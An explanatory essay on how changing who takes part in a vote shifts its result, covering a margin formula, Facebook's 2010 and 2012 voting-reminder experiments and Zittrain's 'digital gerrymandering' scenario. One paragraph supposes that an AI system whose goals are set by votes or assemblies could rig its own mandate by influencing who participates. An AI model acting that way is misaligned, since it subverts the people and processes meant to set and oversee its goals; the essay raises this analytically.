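# Shifting a collective decision by changing who takes part: platforms, turnout and AI systems that learn from votes

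## How a result depends on who takes part

A vote counts only the opinions of the people who take part, and some eligible people usually don't. According to *Who votes when?* (Hamel, Leighley and Nagler, 2026), roughly two-thirds of eligible Americans vote in presidential elections and fewer than half vote in the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. Some eligible people also stay away from referendums, members' meetings and assemblies of citizens. If different people stay away next time, the result can change even if nobody has changed their mind.

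The *eligible body* is everyone entitled to take part in a decision. The *deciding body* is everyone who does take part, such as the voters who turn out or the assembly members who attend. *Turnout* is the share of the eligible body that votes, and *composition* is the mix of groups and opinions within the deciding body. Published turnout figures often use a slightly different denominator. International IDEA's *Voter Turnout Database*, a worldwide collection of election statistics, reports turnout both as a share of registered voters and as a share of the voting-age population. Registers leave out eligible people who never signed up, while the voting-age population includes residents who have no right to vote.

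Each election draws a different group of voters, even when overall turnout hardly changes, according to a Michigan State University explainer on election results. Political scientists call the resulting shifts composition effects, though commentators tend to describe a changed result as a "swing" in public opinion.

### Changing views, participants or rules

Someone who wants a different result can try to change people's views, change who takes part, or change the rules, for instance by redrawing districts or getting a candidate to withdraw. Computer scientists who study voting draw a similar distinction formally. In *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) separate manipulation and bribery, which change only the votes people cast, from "control", which changes the structure of the election but not voters' preferences.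 Control includes adding or deleting voters or candidates, and splitting either group into separate contests. Their example of adding voters is a party that sends vans to carry likely supporters to the polls. For deleting voters, they imagine a broadcaster that favors one candidate and calls Florida for that candidate while polls are still open in the state's more conservative Panhandle, so that people there stay home.

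This scheme groups the vans with gerrymandering. They are better treated separately here, because a party must control a legislature to redraw a district but can hire a van with money alone.

Computational difficulty seems to offer elections little protection against changes in who votes, although early researchers in the field hoped it would make some elections safe from rigging. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who wants to raise the vote share of a coalition of parties under proportional representation. If the outsider knows every voter's preferences, an efficient algorithm can find which voters to add or remove. Adding or removing parties either cannot help the outsider or is computationally hard to plan. Real campaigns do not know every voter's preferences, so they are limited by a lack of information and by the difficulty of getting people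 to vote or stay home.

*Mobilization* means getting people to take part who otherwise would not, and *demobilization* means getting people to stay out who otherwise would take part. Persuasion changes what a participant chooses. Pew Research Center (2023) makes the same distinction in its data, calling people who vote in one election and skip a later one "drop-off" voters and people who switch parties "defectors". A single message can both persuade and mobilize. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that a television advertisement may win over a rival's supporters and also prompt the candidate's own supporters to vote. *Differential mobilization* is an effect on participation that is larger for some groups than for others. It can be deliberate, as with the vans, or an accident of who responds.

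### The margin formula

Suppose the eligible body consists of several groups, and the choice is for or against some option X. A group has n members, a share t of them votes, and a share s of those voters supports X. The group then casts n·t·s votes for X and n·t·(1−s) against, a difference of n·t·(2s−1). Adding up the groups gives the overall margin:

margin = sum over all groups of n · t · (2s − 1)

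X wins if the margin is positive. If turnout in one group changes by Δt and nothing else changes, the margin moves by

n · Δt · (2s − 1)

The factor 2s−1 is the average change in X's margin from each extra voter in that group. It equals 1 in a group that supports X unanimously and 0 in an evenly split group. It is negative in a group that mostly opposes X, which is why campaigns avoid reminding the other side's supporters to vote.

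Here is a worked example with two blocs of equal size.

| | First bloc | Second bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Support for X | 70% | 30% | 50% of eligible people |
| Turnout | 50% | 52% | 51% |
| Votes for X | 17,500 | 7,800 | 25,300 |
| Votes against X | 7,500 | 18,200 | 25,700 |
| Margin | +10,000 | −10,400 | −400 |

X loses by 400 votes. If turnout in the first bloc rises from 50% to 53%, 1,500 more people vote, 1,050 for X and 450 against. This shifts the margin by 600, so X wins by 200, even though none of the 100,000 people has changed their view. The eligible body as a whole splits exactly in half on X, so who voted determined the result in both cases.

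A persuader could have reached the same 200-vote win by getting 300 people to switch sides. Each switcher takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which moves the margin by two. Each extra voter from the first bloc moves it by only 0.4 on average, and even a mobilizer who turned out only supporters would gain one vote per person. Kalla and Broockman, political scientists who study campaigns, make this comparison in a brief on how hard voters are to persuade, and add that the persuasion has to last until election day. Which approach works better also depends on how hard it is to change a mind compared with getting a sympathizer to the polls, and on how many sympathizers are still at home.

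The formula also assumes that the newcomers hold the same views as the people in their group who already vote, which may not be true. If 60% of the 1,500 extra voters had supported X, instead of 70%, they would have added only 300 votes to the margin, and X would still have lost by 100.

### When turnout rises everywhere

In the example above, a reminder that raises turnout equally in both blocs favors neither side. Three more points in each would add 600 votes to the margin and take 600 away. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, make the same point about campaigns in general, writing that mobilizing people indiscriminately in an evenly divided electorate nets zero votes.

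The cancellation depends on the blocs being equal in size. If every group's turnout rises by the same Δt, the margin moves by Δt times the margin X would have if everyone eligible voted. If the first bloc has 60,000 people and the second 40,000, with support still at 70% and 30% and turnout at 40% and 61%, X loses by 160 votes. An untargeted reminder that raises turnout by three points in both blocs adds 1,800 voters from the first and 1,200 from the second, and X wins by 80.

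A general rise in turnout can be seen as good because it moves the result toward what eligible voters as a whole prefer. Lijphart (1997), in *Unequal Participation*, argues that low turnout is biased against less well-off citizens and gives them less influence, and recommends compulsory voting. But higher turnout still favors one side, and not always the side people expect. Split Ticket's *Turnout In The 2024 Election* (2025) reports that Americans who did not vote in 2024 leaned toward Donald Trump, so their votes would have increased his margin of victory. Some of them had voted for Joe Biden in 2020, but it would have been a mistake to count them all as missing votes for Kamala Harris.

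### How far composition moves results

In theory, who takes part can change a result almost without limit. *How a minority can win* (Landgren, Juul and Strogatz, 2021) models voters who never change their minds and decide only whether to vote. Each voter assumes that everyone they are connected to will vote, and takes part only if their own vote would produce a tie or a one-vote win within that group. A voter with k neighbors who agree and m who disagree therefore votes only if m − k is 0 or 1. Voters surrounded by allies or opponents abstain because they think the contest is already won or lost.

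Landgren and colleagues' smallest example puts nine people in a ring, five orange and four purple. Two orange voters sit between other orange voters and stay home out of complacency. A third sits between two purple voters and gives up, so purple wins 4–2. In larger simulated electorates with random connections, such upsets are rare. With an 80 to 20 majority, the minority wins less than a fifth of the time even under the conditions most favorable to it. Upsets become common when each camp forms a close-knit community with some ties to the other. Members of the majority then know mostly each other and become complacent, while members of the minority know about as many opponents as allies and so believe their votes count. For some densities of connection, the minority wins more than half the time. The decision rule is very crude, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds in more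 realistic models.

Estimates from real elections are smaller, though not negligible. Hamel and colleagues measure composition with a *representation ratio*, a group's share of voters divided by its share of adult citizens. This equals the group's turnout divided by overall turnout, so a group with 60% turnout is underrepresented if overall turnout is 70% and overrepresented if it is 50%. In data from 1994 to 2024, Americans aged 18 to 29 have a ratio of 0.78 in presidential years and 0.57 in midterms. If they were 20% of adult citizens, they would make up about 16% of voters in presidential years and 11% in midterms. Hamel and colleagues then recalculated the 2022 midterm result with the age mix of the 2020 electorate, keeping each age group's 2022 vote choice. The Democratic share of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives rose by 1.5 points, to 50.1%. Like the margin formula,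 this calculation assumes that the young people who stayed home would have voted like those who turned out.

In *Not by turnout alone*, Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021) compared the effects of changes in who voted (composition) and of people switching parties between the American presidential elections of 2012 and 2016. They matched the turnout records of 37 million registered voters in six states with the results from each precinct, the smallest area for which officials publish vote counts. Composition had the larger effect in Nevada and Georgia, and vote switching had the larger effect in the other four states. In Michigan, the typical precinct moved 101 votes toward the Republicans, while the party balance of the people voting there moved by only about two. Ballots are secret, so these are inferences from precinct totals. The method also counts a loyal voter who moves house as two different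 people, which if anything exaggerates the effect of composition.

By contrast, Hill's *Changing votes or changing voters?* estimates that in Florida's contests for house, governor and senate, changes in turnout shifted the result by 8.6 points on average and swing voters by 4.1. The disagreement may come partly from the offices at stake, since earlier research also found that changes in who votes mattered more in congressional elections than in presidential ones. No single ratio between the two effects seems to hold for all elections.

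Both studies compare one election with another, and many things change turnout between elections besides deliberate efforts to change it. The best large-scale evidence of what deliberate effort can do comes from the 2012 presidential campaign. Enos and Fowler, in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, compared people who lived in the same television market but on opposite sides of a state border. Both groups saw the same advertisements and news, but the campaigns concentrated their canvassing, calls and mail on those in the contested state. Enos and Fowler conclude that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out 2.6 million people who would otherwise have stayed home. Miller, using a model of how campaigns allocate effort, puts the gap between contested and other states at 6.1 points. He attributes two-thirds of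 it to mobilization and the rest to people's sense that a vote counts for more in a close state. Because two rival campaigns were mobilizing voters in these states, their gains largely offset each other, and the net effect on the margin was far smaller than 2.6 million votes.

A single effort has a smaller effect still. Enos and Fowler cite more than 200 experiments in which the average effect of a contact ranged from 0.4 points of turnout for a phone call to 1.0 for a visit at the door. In the two-bloc example, one extra point of turnout in the first bloc means 200 more votes out of roughly 51,000. That would reverse a defeat by 150 votes but not one by 4,000, which would take 20 extra points. Nickerson and Rogers calculate what a campaign in Florida would gain by choosing whom to mobilize with individual predictions of support instead of precinct averages. If mobilization raises turnout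 by one point among the people the campaign reaches, the gain is 8,525 votes. That would have decided the state in the presidential election of 2000, but it was only 11% of Barack Obama's margin there in 2012.

Who takes part also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would let votes or assemblies set an AI system's goals. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved the AI company Anthropic, members of the public suggested and voted on principles for a model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes that experiment and judges that companies have explored such efforts without meaningfully adopting them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, after which the company changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026)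 proposes using juries and voting rules, and warns that the jury's composition affects whose values the system ends up with. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a global citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced systems develop. The goal or rule that such a decision gives to an AI system is its *mandate*. The same system may also remind people to vote, as Facebook did on election days in 2010 and 2012, or recruit the assembly's members and answer their questions. It could then alter its own mandate by influencing who takes part, without changing anyone's view. Alignment researchers would call its way of learning goals "riggable".

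## Facebook's election-day messages of 2010 and 2012

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a reminder to vote at the top of the page. Facebook withheld it from a random 1% of users so that researchers could compare turnout with and without it. The reminder mentioned no party or candidate, so it could affect a result only by changing who voted. Facebook ran a second experiment at the 2012 presidential election.

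### The 2010 experiment

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues divided users into three groups. The largest, with 60,055,176 users, saw a message that encouraged them to vote. It included a link to a list of polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the Facebook users who had reported voting, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. A second group of 611,044 users saw the same message without the profile pictures. The control group, the remaining 613,096 users, saw no message.

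Of the users who saw the message with faces, 20.04% clicked the button, compared with 17.96% of those who saw it without faces. A click tells a user's friends that the user has voted, but people may click or not click for many reasons besides whether they voted. Bond (2013), in *Essays in American Political Behavior*, compared clicks with official voting records. Among people recorded as having voted, about 1.59 million had clicked the button and 1.66 million had not. Another 241,000 people had clicked it but were recorded as not having voted.

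The researchers therefore needed the records themselves. American states keep public lists of who voted, though not of how they voted. Facebook did not want anyone to link a particular user to a particular record, so Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013), in *Yahtzee*, devised a way to match the two sources through small random groups. A scrambling function turned each registered voter's name and birth date into a number that placed the person in a group of about five. The researchers counted how many people in each group had voted. Facebook then ran its users' names and birth dates through the same function and assigned each user the count for the matching group.

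One such count reveals almost nothing about an individual. But someone who voted always adds one voter to their own group, so over many rounds with new groups, their counts are slightly higher than average. After 65 to 125 rounds, depending on the state, the procedure could sort users into voters, abstainers and people with no matching record with about 95% accuracy. It matched 6,338,882 users in 13 states, about one in three of the users there. Older users were easier to match than younger ones.

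| Group in 2010 | Users | Clicked "I Voted" | Turnout compared with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with friends' faces | 60,055,176 | 20.04% | +0.39 points (standard error 0.17) |
| Message without faces | 611,044 | 17.96% | 0.00 points (standard error 0.28) |
| No message | 613,096 | no button | |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance in the random draw. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and the effect of the message with faces is. That message brought out about one extra voter for every 256 people. This is close to the average effect of a campaign phone call in the experiments that Enos and Fowler cite, and Facebook could deliver the message to 60 million people in a day.

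These are *intent-to-treat effects*, the average effects of being assigned a message, whether or not users saw it in time to matter. Some users had already voted by post, and others logged in too late to go to the polls. The effect on people the message could still have influenced would be larger.

The estimated effect of the reminder without faces is zero, but this does not show that such a reminder does nothing. With a standard error of 0.28, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about half a point below zero to half a point above, a range that includes the 0.39 points estimated for the message with faces. The direct comparison between the two messages is better evidence that faces mattered. It also gave a difference of 0.39 points, which Bond and colleagues report as significant.

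### Votes through close friends

A person who decides to vote may mention it to a friend or offer a lift to the polling place. *Spillover* is the effect of a message on people who did not receive it but know someone who did. In this experiment, most friends of recipients had also received the message, so the question was whether showing it to a user's friends affected the user beyond the effect of seeing it directly.

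Bond and colleagues divided friendships into ten equal bands by how much the two people interacted on the site. Within each band, they compared the friends of people who had seen the faces with the friends of people in the control group. Friends tend to resemble each other, which makes influence hard to detect by observation alone. Because the message was assigned at random, resemblance could not explain a difference between the two groups of friends.

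For actual voting, the effect was near zero in most bands and rose sharply in the top two. The researchers then defined "close friends" as pairs in those top two bands. An average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who saw the faces raised a user's probability of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues think some of the influence may have passed in person, since close friends on Facebook are likely to be close in everyday life as well.

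Ordinary significance tests assume that observations are independent. Friendship data violate that assumption because one user can be the friend of dozens of others in the sample. The researchers therefore kept the real friendship network and voting behavior, randomly reassigned the labels that recorded who had seen which message, and recalculated the per-friend effect. Any effect that appears after this reshuffling is due to chance, so repeating it many times shows how large an effect to expect from chance alone. In 2010, 95% of the reshuffled estimates for close friends fell between −0.181 and +0.174 points, and the real estimate of 0.224 lay outside that range.

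Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the American voting-age population.

### The 2012 replication

Reminders usually work less well in presidential elections, because more people vote anyway and campaigns have already contacted many of those who might not. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment on election day in 2012 to see whether there would still be an effect (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

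The 2012 experiment also separated two things that the 2010 experiment had combined. In 2010, people who saw the message at the top of the page could also see stories further down about friends who had reported voting. In 2012, the researchers randomly assigned the message at the top (the "banner") and the stories (the "feed") independently of each other. The banner contained a reminder, a polling-place link, a button and the names of up to four friends who had reported voting. Feed stories mentioned only that a friend had voted, and appeared among the other posts in the user's feed. In this two-by-two design, 96% of users got both, 2% only the banner, 1% only the feed stories and 1% neither.

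More than 254 million accounts were eligible. Bond and colleagues count only 236 million people of voting age for 2010, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or false. The analysis used the 15,060,897 accounts that exactly matched a voter record in the same 13 states.

The owners of about a third of those accounts did not log in on election day and could hardly have seen the banner. The 2010 analysis had included only people who logged in. Jones and colleagues could not do the same, because in 2012 Facebook also sent phone notifications to some people in the banner group and to no one in the control group. Some people opened Facebook because of the notification, while their counterparts in the control group stayed away. The users who logged in were therefore no longer comparable across the two groups, and they differed measurably in age. If the notification had mostly drawn in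 casual users who seldom vote, for example, a comparison limited to people who logged in could have made a helpful banner look harmful.

Jones and colleagues therefore compared everyone assigned to the banner and feed stories with everyone assigned to neither, whether or not they had logged in. Turnout was 74.08% among the 14,458,236 people in the first group and 73.91% among the 150,139 in the second. The difference of 0.17 points was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.40. They then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, a standard way to correct for small chance differences between groups, since past voting predicts future voting well. The estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

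The adjustment barely narrowed the interval. The result became significant mainly because the estimate went up. Presumably, the group that got neither message happened to contain slightly more habitual voters. That is a legitimate reason to adjust, but the 2012 finding depends on the adjustment.

Including people who never logged in dilutes the effect. Dividing 0.24 by the share of people who did log in gives about 0.35 points, close to the 0.39 of 2010. This assumes that the message had no effect on people who stayed logged out, which may not be quite right, since a notification can remind someone to vote even if they don't open it.

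Neither the banner nor the feed stories had a significant effect alone, with estimates of 0.12 and 0.10 points. Spillover came only from the banner. Each close friend who received it raised a person's probability of voting by about 0.10 points. In 1,000 random reshuffles of the data, 99% of the estimates fell between −0.09 and +0.07, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. The spillover estimate for the feed stories was 0.01 points, well within the range of chance. The banner had a button and a polling-place link that the feed stories lacked, so the difference may not be due to its position on the page.

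### From percentage points to votes

Jones and colleagues estimate that the 2012 message brought out about 270,000 people, and they publish the figures behind that total. The direct part starts with the 14.5 million matched people who were assigned both treatments:

0.0024 × 14.5 million = 34,800 extra voters

The 13 states hold about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national figure is

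34,800 ÷ 0.40 = 87,000, or roughly 90,000

For the indirect part, each person had about five close friends, and each treated friend added 0.10 points:

0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million = 72,500 extra voters

72,500 ÷ 0.40 = 181,250, or roughly 180,000

The calculation assumes that people in the other 37 states responded in the same way. It also assumes that the message had no effect on users without a matching voter record. Many of those users were probably registered under a slightly different name, so the second assumption makes the total too low if they responded at all.

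The rounded totals are less exact than they look. The confidence interval around the 2012 central estimate of 0.24 points corresponds to a direct effect of about 11,000 to 160,000 votes. The unadjusted estimate of 0.17 points would give about 62,000.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the direct figure for 2010, since 0.0039 times 6.3 million, divided by 0.40, is about 61,000. The match is worse for the indirect votes. Bond and colleagues' average of ten close friends per user gives about 350,000, but their published estimate is 282,000, which corresponds to eight friends. They may have used a lower average for the matched users.

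Facebook's message ran for one day and brought out 270,000 extra voters, about a tenth of the number that Enos and Fowler attribute to the two presidential campaigns of 2012.

### How firm the estimates are

The 2010 experiment had 61 million participants, but the smaller group in a comparison limits its precision, and the control groups were small in both 2010 and 2012. According to the tables in Bond's dissertation, only about 63,000 people in the 2010 control group had a matching voter record. The direct effect found in 2010, in what was then the largest turnout experiment, was 0.39 percentage points. In a control group of that size, this amounts to about 250 fewer voters than there would have been at the turnout rate of the group it was compared with.

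The reported standard errors for 2010 are also slightly inconsistent. The faceless-message group and the control group were almost the same size, so the reported standard error of 0.28 for the difference between them implies about 0.20 for each group. The group that saw faces was about a hundred times larger and adds almost no error, so comparing it with the control group should also give about 0.20, but the reported figure is 0.17. Bond gives 0.19 for the same comparison. With a standard error of 0.19 or 0.20, the effect is almost exactly two standard errors from zero, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

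Neither experiment would be very convincing alone, but both estimates of the direct effect are positive. Expressing both per person who logged in and weighting them by their precision gives an average of about 0.37 points, with a standard error of about 0.12, which is three standard errors from zero. With the unadjusted 2012 estimate, the average is about 0.31 points, still more than two standard errors from zero. A small direct effect therefore seems likely, though its size is quite uncertain.

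Relying on matched users is probably a less serious problem, because random assignment still makes the comparison among them fair. Matching errors would tend to shrink the measured effect, by about a tenth if the 2010 procedure misclassified 5% of voters as abstainers and 5% of abstainers as voters. Applying the result to people who weren't matched is harder. Young people are overrepresented on Facebook but underrepresented among the matched users, so both estimates give them too little weight, which matters if they responded differently from older people.

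The spillover estimates account for most of the votes attributed to the messages, but they deserve more caution than the direct estimates, partly because of how close friends were defined. Bond and colleagues used the top 20% of friendships by interaction, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary and one that coincides with the two bands in which they had found an effect. A cut-off chosen after seeing where the effect lies makes the effect look stronger than one fixed in advance. For 2012, Jones and colleagues used the top 10%, and the per-friend effect was less than half as large. The replication supports the claim that the message spreads between close friends, but it does not test the original cut-off.

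The totals also assume that the effects of several friends simply add up. In 2010, 98% of users saw the faces, so a user with ten close friends had about a one in ten chance of having any of them in the control group, and well under a 1% chance of having two or more. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of one close friend missing the message, but it provided almost no evidence about the effect of all ten missing it, and the estimate of 280,000 votes depends on that second effect. If the second or fifth friend's encouragement adds less than the first, the total will be wrong. The 2012 experiment has the same weakness.

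The size of the 2010 spillover is itself a reason to doubt it. It implies that people become about 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote if all their close friends see a Facebook message. In the experiments that Enos and Fowler cite, a visit from a canvasser raised that likelihood by 1.0 point. The corresponding Facebook figure for 2012 was 0.5 points, which is easier to believe.

### Which side gained

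Neither paper reports a partisan effect. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, to illustrate that small changes in turnout could affect results. But the 340,000 extra votes are a total across all parties, and the experiments did not measure each party's share.

They also could not easily have done so. The three groups of 2010 were balanced by party and ideology, but fewer than 1% of users stated such views in their profiles. Bond also found that the matched sample was too small to detect differences in the effect on voting between parts of the population.

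Bond tested whether the message worked better on people who were likely to vote anyway. He used characteristics such as age and education to estimate each user's *voting propensity*, the probability that they would vote if nobody contacted them. He found no significant difference in the message's effect between people with high and low propensities, and concluded that it affected them equally. His estimate of the difference is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because its margin of error, about 0.4 points for each standard deviation of propensity, is as large as the message's average effect.

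Clicks gave clearer results because the analysis could include tens of millions of users. Adding friends' faces raised the rate of "I Voted" clicks nearly four times as much among users aged 50 and over as among those aged 18 to 24. If voting followed the same pattern, showing everyone the same message would have made voters older on average. But Bond's comparison showed that clicks are a poor guide to votes.

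Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014), by contrast, argued that women, young people and city dwellers were more likely to use Facebook, so a message shown evenly to all users in 2012 probably brought out more supporters of Barack Obama than of Mitt Romney. That is plausible, but the article gave no measurement of it. If 55% of the 270,000 extra voters had chosen Obama and the rest Romney, Obama would have gained a net 27,000 votes, spread over the whole country. With a message shown only to one side's supporters, far fewer of the extra votes would cancel out.

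### Voting reminders after 2012

In 2012, some users saw the button only late in the afternoon, and others never saw it. Two years later a Facebook vice president, Michael Buckley, told Mother Jones that software bugs had excluded many people, in addition to the planned control groups. He said that distribution had been entirely random and that the company had tested different wordings of the button, which made no difference to how well it got people to the polls. If the bugs affected all groups equally, they would have diluted the effect but not biased the experiment.

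The same article described a separate experiment that Facebook had not announced to users. In the three months before the 2012 election, the company moved news stories shared by friends to the top of the feeds of 1.9 million people. The change had its strongest effect among occasional Facebook users. In a survey of those users after the election, self-reported turnout rose from 64% to more than 67%. A three-point effect would be many times larger than the banner's, but people often misreport whether they voted, and nobody checked these answers against voting records.

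Results from the election-day experiment took several years to appear. Kiderra wrote in *Poked to Vote*, an article for the University of California, San Diego, that the experiment would also examine which messages worked best and which people most influenced others. A conference talk, *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), presented findings from both elections. The full paper, published in 2017, compares the banner with the feed stories but does not report which users were most influential.

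Facebook had also taken the button abroad. It used it in India's national elections in the spring of 2014, and 24.6 million Brazilians saw it in the first round of their election that year. For the American midterms that November, Buckley said that almost every adult user would see the button and that the company would not run experiments with it. This answered the complaint about secret research, but showing the button to almost everyone left no control group for measuring its effect.

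Later reminders dealt more with registration and official information. In July 2020 Facebook placed a box about registering to vote at the top of the feed of every American user of voting age (Peters, *Facebook will pin voting registration links*). In September 2022 the company, by then called Meta, used notifications in the same place to send people to sources such as their state's election website. It also offered "I Registered to Vote" stickers on Instagram (Meta, 2022). Meta's *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet 2* describes similar notifications in 2024. Meta said it was continuing them on Facebook and Instagram for the 2026 midterms, including during the primaries.

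Meta also affects other people's appeals to vote. On 17 October 2026, it suspended a protest coalition's Instagram account for about an hour and a half in the middle of an early-voting drive, according to the No Kings Coalition (2026). Meta later blamed an error in its systems, Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*.

The 2017 paper appears to be the latest published randomized test of how a Facebook voting reminder affects turnout. Its results and those of 2010 are of limited help in judging the newer notifications. A link to official information resembles the faceless message of 2010, which had no detectable effect, but that message appeared on election day, when it was too late to register in most of the country. A notice in September can still reach unregistered people. Both experiments left these people out because the researchers measured turnout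 only among users they could find in the voter files.

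## Showing a voting reminder to one side only

In 2010 Facebook randomly chose which users would not see its voting reminder. In a 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines Facebook choosing them by their politics instead. In his scenario, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, favors one candidate in a close election. Facebook shows a truthful reminder only to users it expects to vote for that candidate, and the extra votes change the result.

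Zittrain called this *digital gerrymandering*. His definition in the Harvard Law Review, quoted in Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics*, covers any intermediary that selects information to suit its own agenda instead of serving its users. Because the definition depends on motive, it excludes a platform that reached mostly one side by accident, even though that platform could change a result just as much.

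### What the argument assumes

The reminder works only if it gets people to vote who would otherwise stay home. In the 2010 experiment, only the message with friends' faces had a detectable effect, so the argument applies most clearly to social networks.

The platform also has to know which side its users are on. Zittrain points out that the pages people "like" can predict their views and party, even if they never state them. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. If 90% of the people who see the reminder favor one side, each extra voter adds 0.8 votes to that side's margin on average. At 70% the gain is half as large, so the platform has to show the reminder to twice as many people for the same effect.

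Showing the reminder only to selected users is the easiest part. In its experiments, Facebook showed different users different messages on the same day, and any service that personalizes its pages can do the same.

Finally, outsiders must be unable to see that only one side is getting the reminder. Feeds make this hard to see because no two are the same, so users have nothing to compare theirs with. People who never received the reminder have the most reason to complain, but they may not know it existed. By contrast, anyone can notice a political message on a shared home page, as when Google blacked out its logo in January 2012 to protest against an internet piracy bill.

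Zittrain thinks the main deterrent is that angry users would leave the company, which would hurt its revenue and reputation. That deterrent works only if users find out. Employees would probably know, since somebody has to write the rule that decides who sees the message. A leak may therefore be a bigger risk to the company than detection from outside.

### How many users it would take

The margin formula gives the number of people who would have to see a one-sided reminder:

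users needed = margin to overturn ÷ (effect on turnout × (2s − 1))

Here s is the share of recipients who favor the platform's candidate. If s is 90% and the direct effect is the same as in 2010, the divisor is 0.0039 × 0.8, or 0.00312. The 2010 effect is about 5.7 times larger if it also includes votes gained through close friends.

| | Florida, 2000 | Wisconsin, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning margin | 537 votes | 22,748 votes |
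| Users needed, direct effect only | 172,000 | 7.3 million |
| Users needed, with full 2010 spillover | 30,000 | 1.3 million |

A platform could plausibly have overturned the Florida result. The reminder's direct effect is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval implies that the platform would have had to reach between about 93,000 and 1.2 million users. Even the higher number is feasible in a state where nearly six million people voted. The platform would not have needed to know in advance that Florida would be so close, because it could have sent the reminder to likely supporters in every contested state at almost no cost.

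The direct effect alone could not have swung Wisconsin in 2016, because the platform would have needed 7.3 million recipients and the state had fewer than six million residents. The lower figure of 1.3 million is optimistic, even leaving aside the doubts about the size of the 2010 spillover, because it assumes that the recipients' close friends also favor the platform's candidate by 90% to 10%. If the friends split 70 to 30, the platform needs about 2.2 million recipients. If they split evenly, their extra votes cancel out and the platform needs 7.3 million again.

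### Parties also choose whom to mobilize

One could object that political parties do this at every election. *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence* (Ross and Spencer, 2024) describes how campaigns with limited budgets choose whom to contact by how likely people are to vote and to support their candidate. Nobody expects a party to encourage its opponents' supporters to vote, and a company with a political preference might claim the same freedom.

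But a party's canvassers say who they work for, while a reminder at the top of a feed looks like a public service. People who know a message comes from a campaign can ask why they received it. This matters more for accountability than for turnout, because an accurate reminder may work equally well whoever sends it.

Parties also have rivals whose mobilization largely offsets their own, but a platform that reminded only one side's supporters would have no opponent of similar reach reminding the other's. Nextgov's *How Facebook Could Tilt the 2016 Election* (2016) compares the situation with the 1970s and 1980s, when critics worried that the United States had only three major television networks. A second large platform with the opposite politics would restore some balance, though the result would then depend on whether the two companies' efforts happened to cancel out.

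The reply that users expect neutrality is weaker. Zittrain argues that people expect a feed or search page to show what is relevant to them, but he concedes that the companies do not promise neutral algorithms. Google has come close to promising neutrality. In 2019 one of its executives, Karan Bhatia, told the Senate that Google was not politically biased, and in 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee that the company would do nothing to "politically tilt anything one way or the other". Users of X have less reason to expect neutrality, because its owner, Elon Musk, openly backed Donald Trump in 2024, but they too cannot easily check who receives its reminders.

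The objection also assumes that selective mobilization by parties is harmless, which Ross and Spencer dispute. They find that poor people vote at lower rates in states that give campaigns individual voting histories, and that campaigns become far less likely to contact the poor after a state starts sharing those histories. If they are right, a platform that does the same thing as parties has a weak defense in pointing to them.

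### What is wrong if every message is true

The people who receive the reminder have little to complain about, since they get accurate information and make their own choice. Those who don't can still vote, and a company does not normally owe anyone a reminder.

The harm of a one-sided reminder is easier to see next to a reminder for everyone. If the two sides are equal in size and respond equally, a general reminder favors neither. If the platform leaves out one side, the favored candidate gets no more votes than under a general reminder. The margin changes only because some opponents who would have voted after seeing the reminder don't vote, so compared with a general reminder, the one-sided version is a form of demobilization.

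Reminding only one side does not always make the result less representative. In the earlier example of two unequal blocs, X lost although most eligible people supported it. A reminder sent only to the larger bloc would have produced the result the majority wanted. The objection must therefore rest partly on who chose the group that decides. In Zittrain's scenario, a company with a stake in the result makes that choice using personal data that people supplied for other purposes, and nobody outside the company can check it.

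An election office that sent polling-place notices only to one party's supporters would be doing wrong, even if every notice was accurate, because it owes all voters the same service. People disagree about whether a private platform has a similar duty. To answer this, Zittrain draws on a proposal by Jack Balkin of Yale Law School to treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries such as lawyers and doctors learn sensitive things about their clients and patients, and may not use that knowledge for outside purposes. A platform under a similar duty could still personalize its pages to suit users, but not to advance its own ideology. It might also have to keep records of how it uses personal data and let people view their feeds without personalization.

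Zittrain would make this status voluntary and use tax breaks or legal immunities to encourage companies to accept it. That could help an honest company earn trust. But the Facebook of the thought experiment would have good reason to refuse, or to accept the duty and secretly break it.

### Documented cases and allegations

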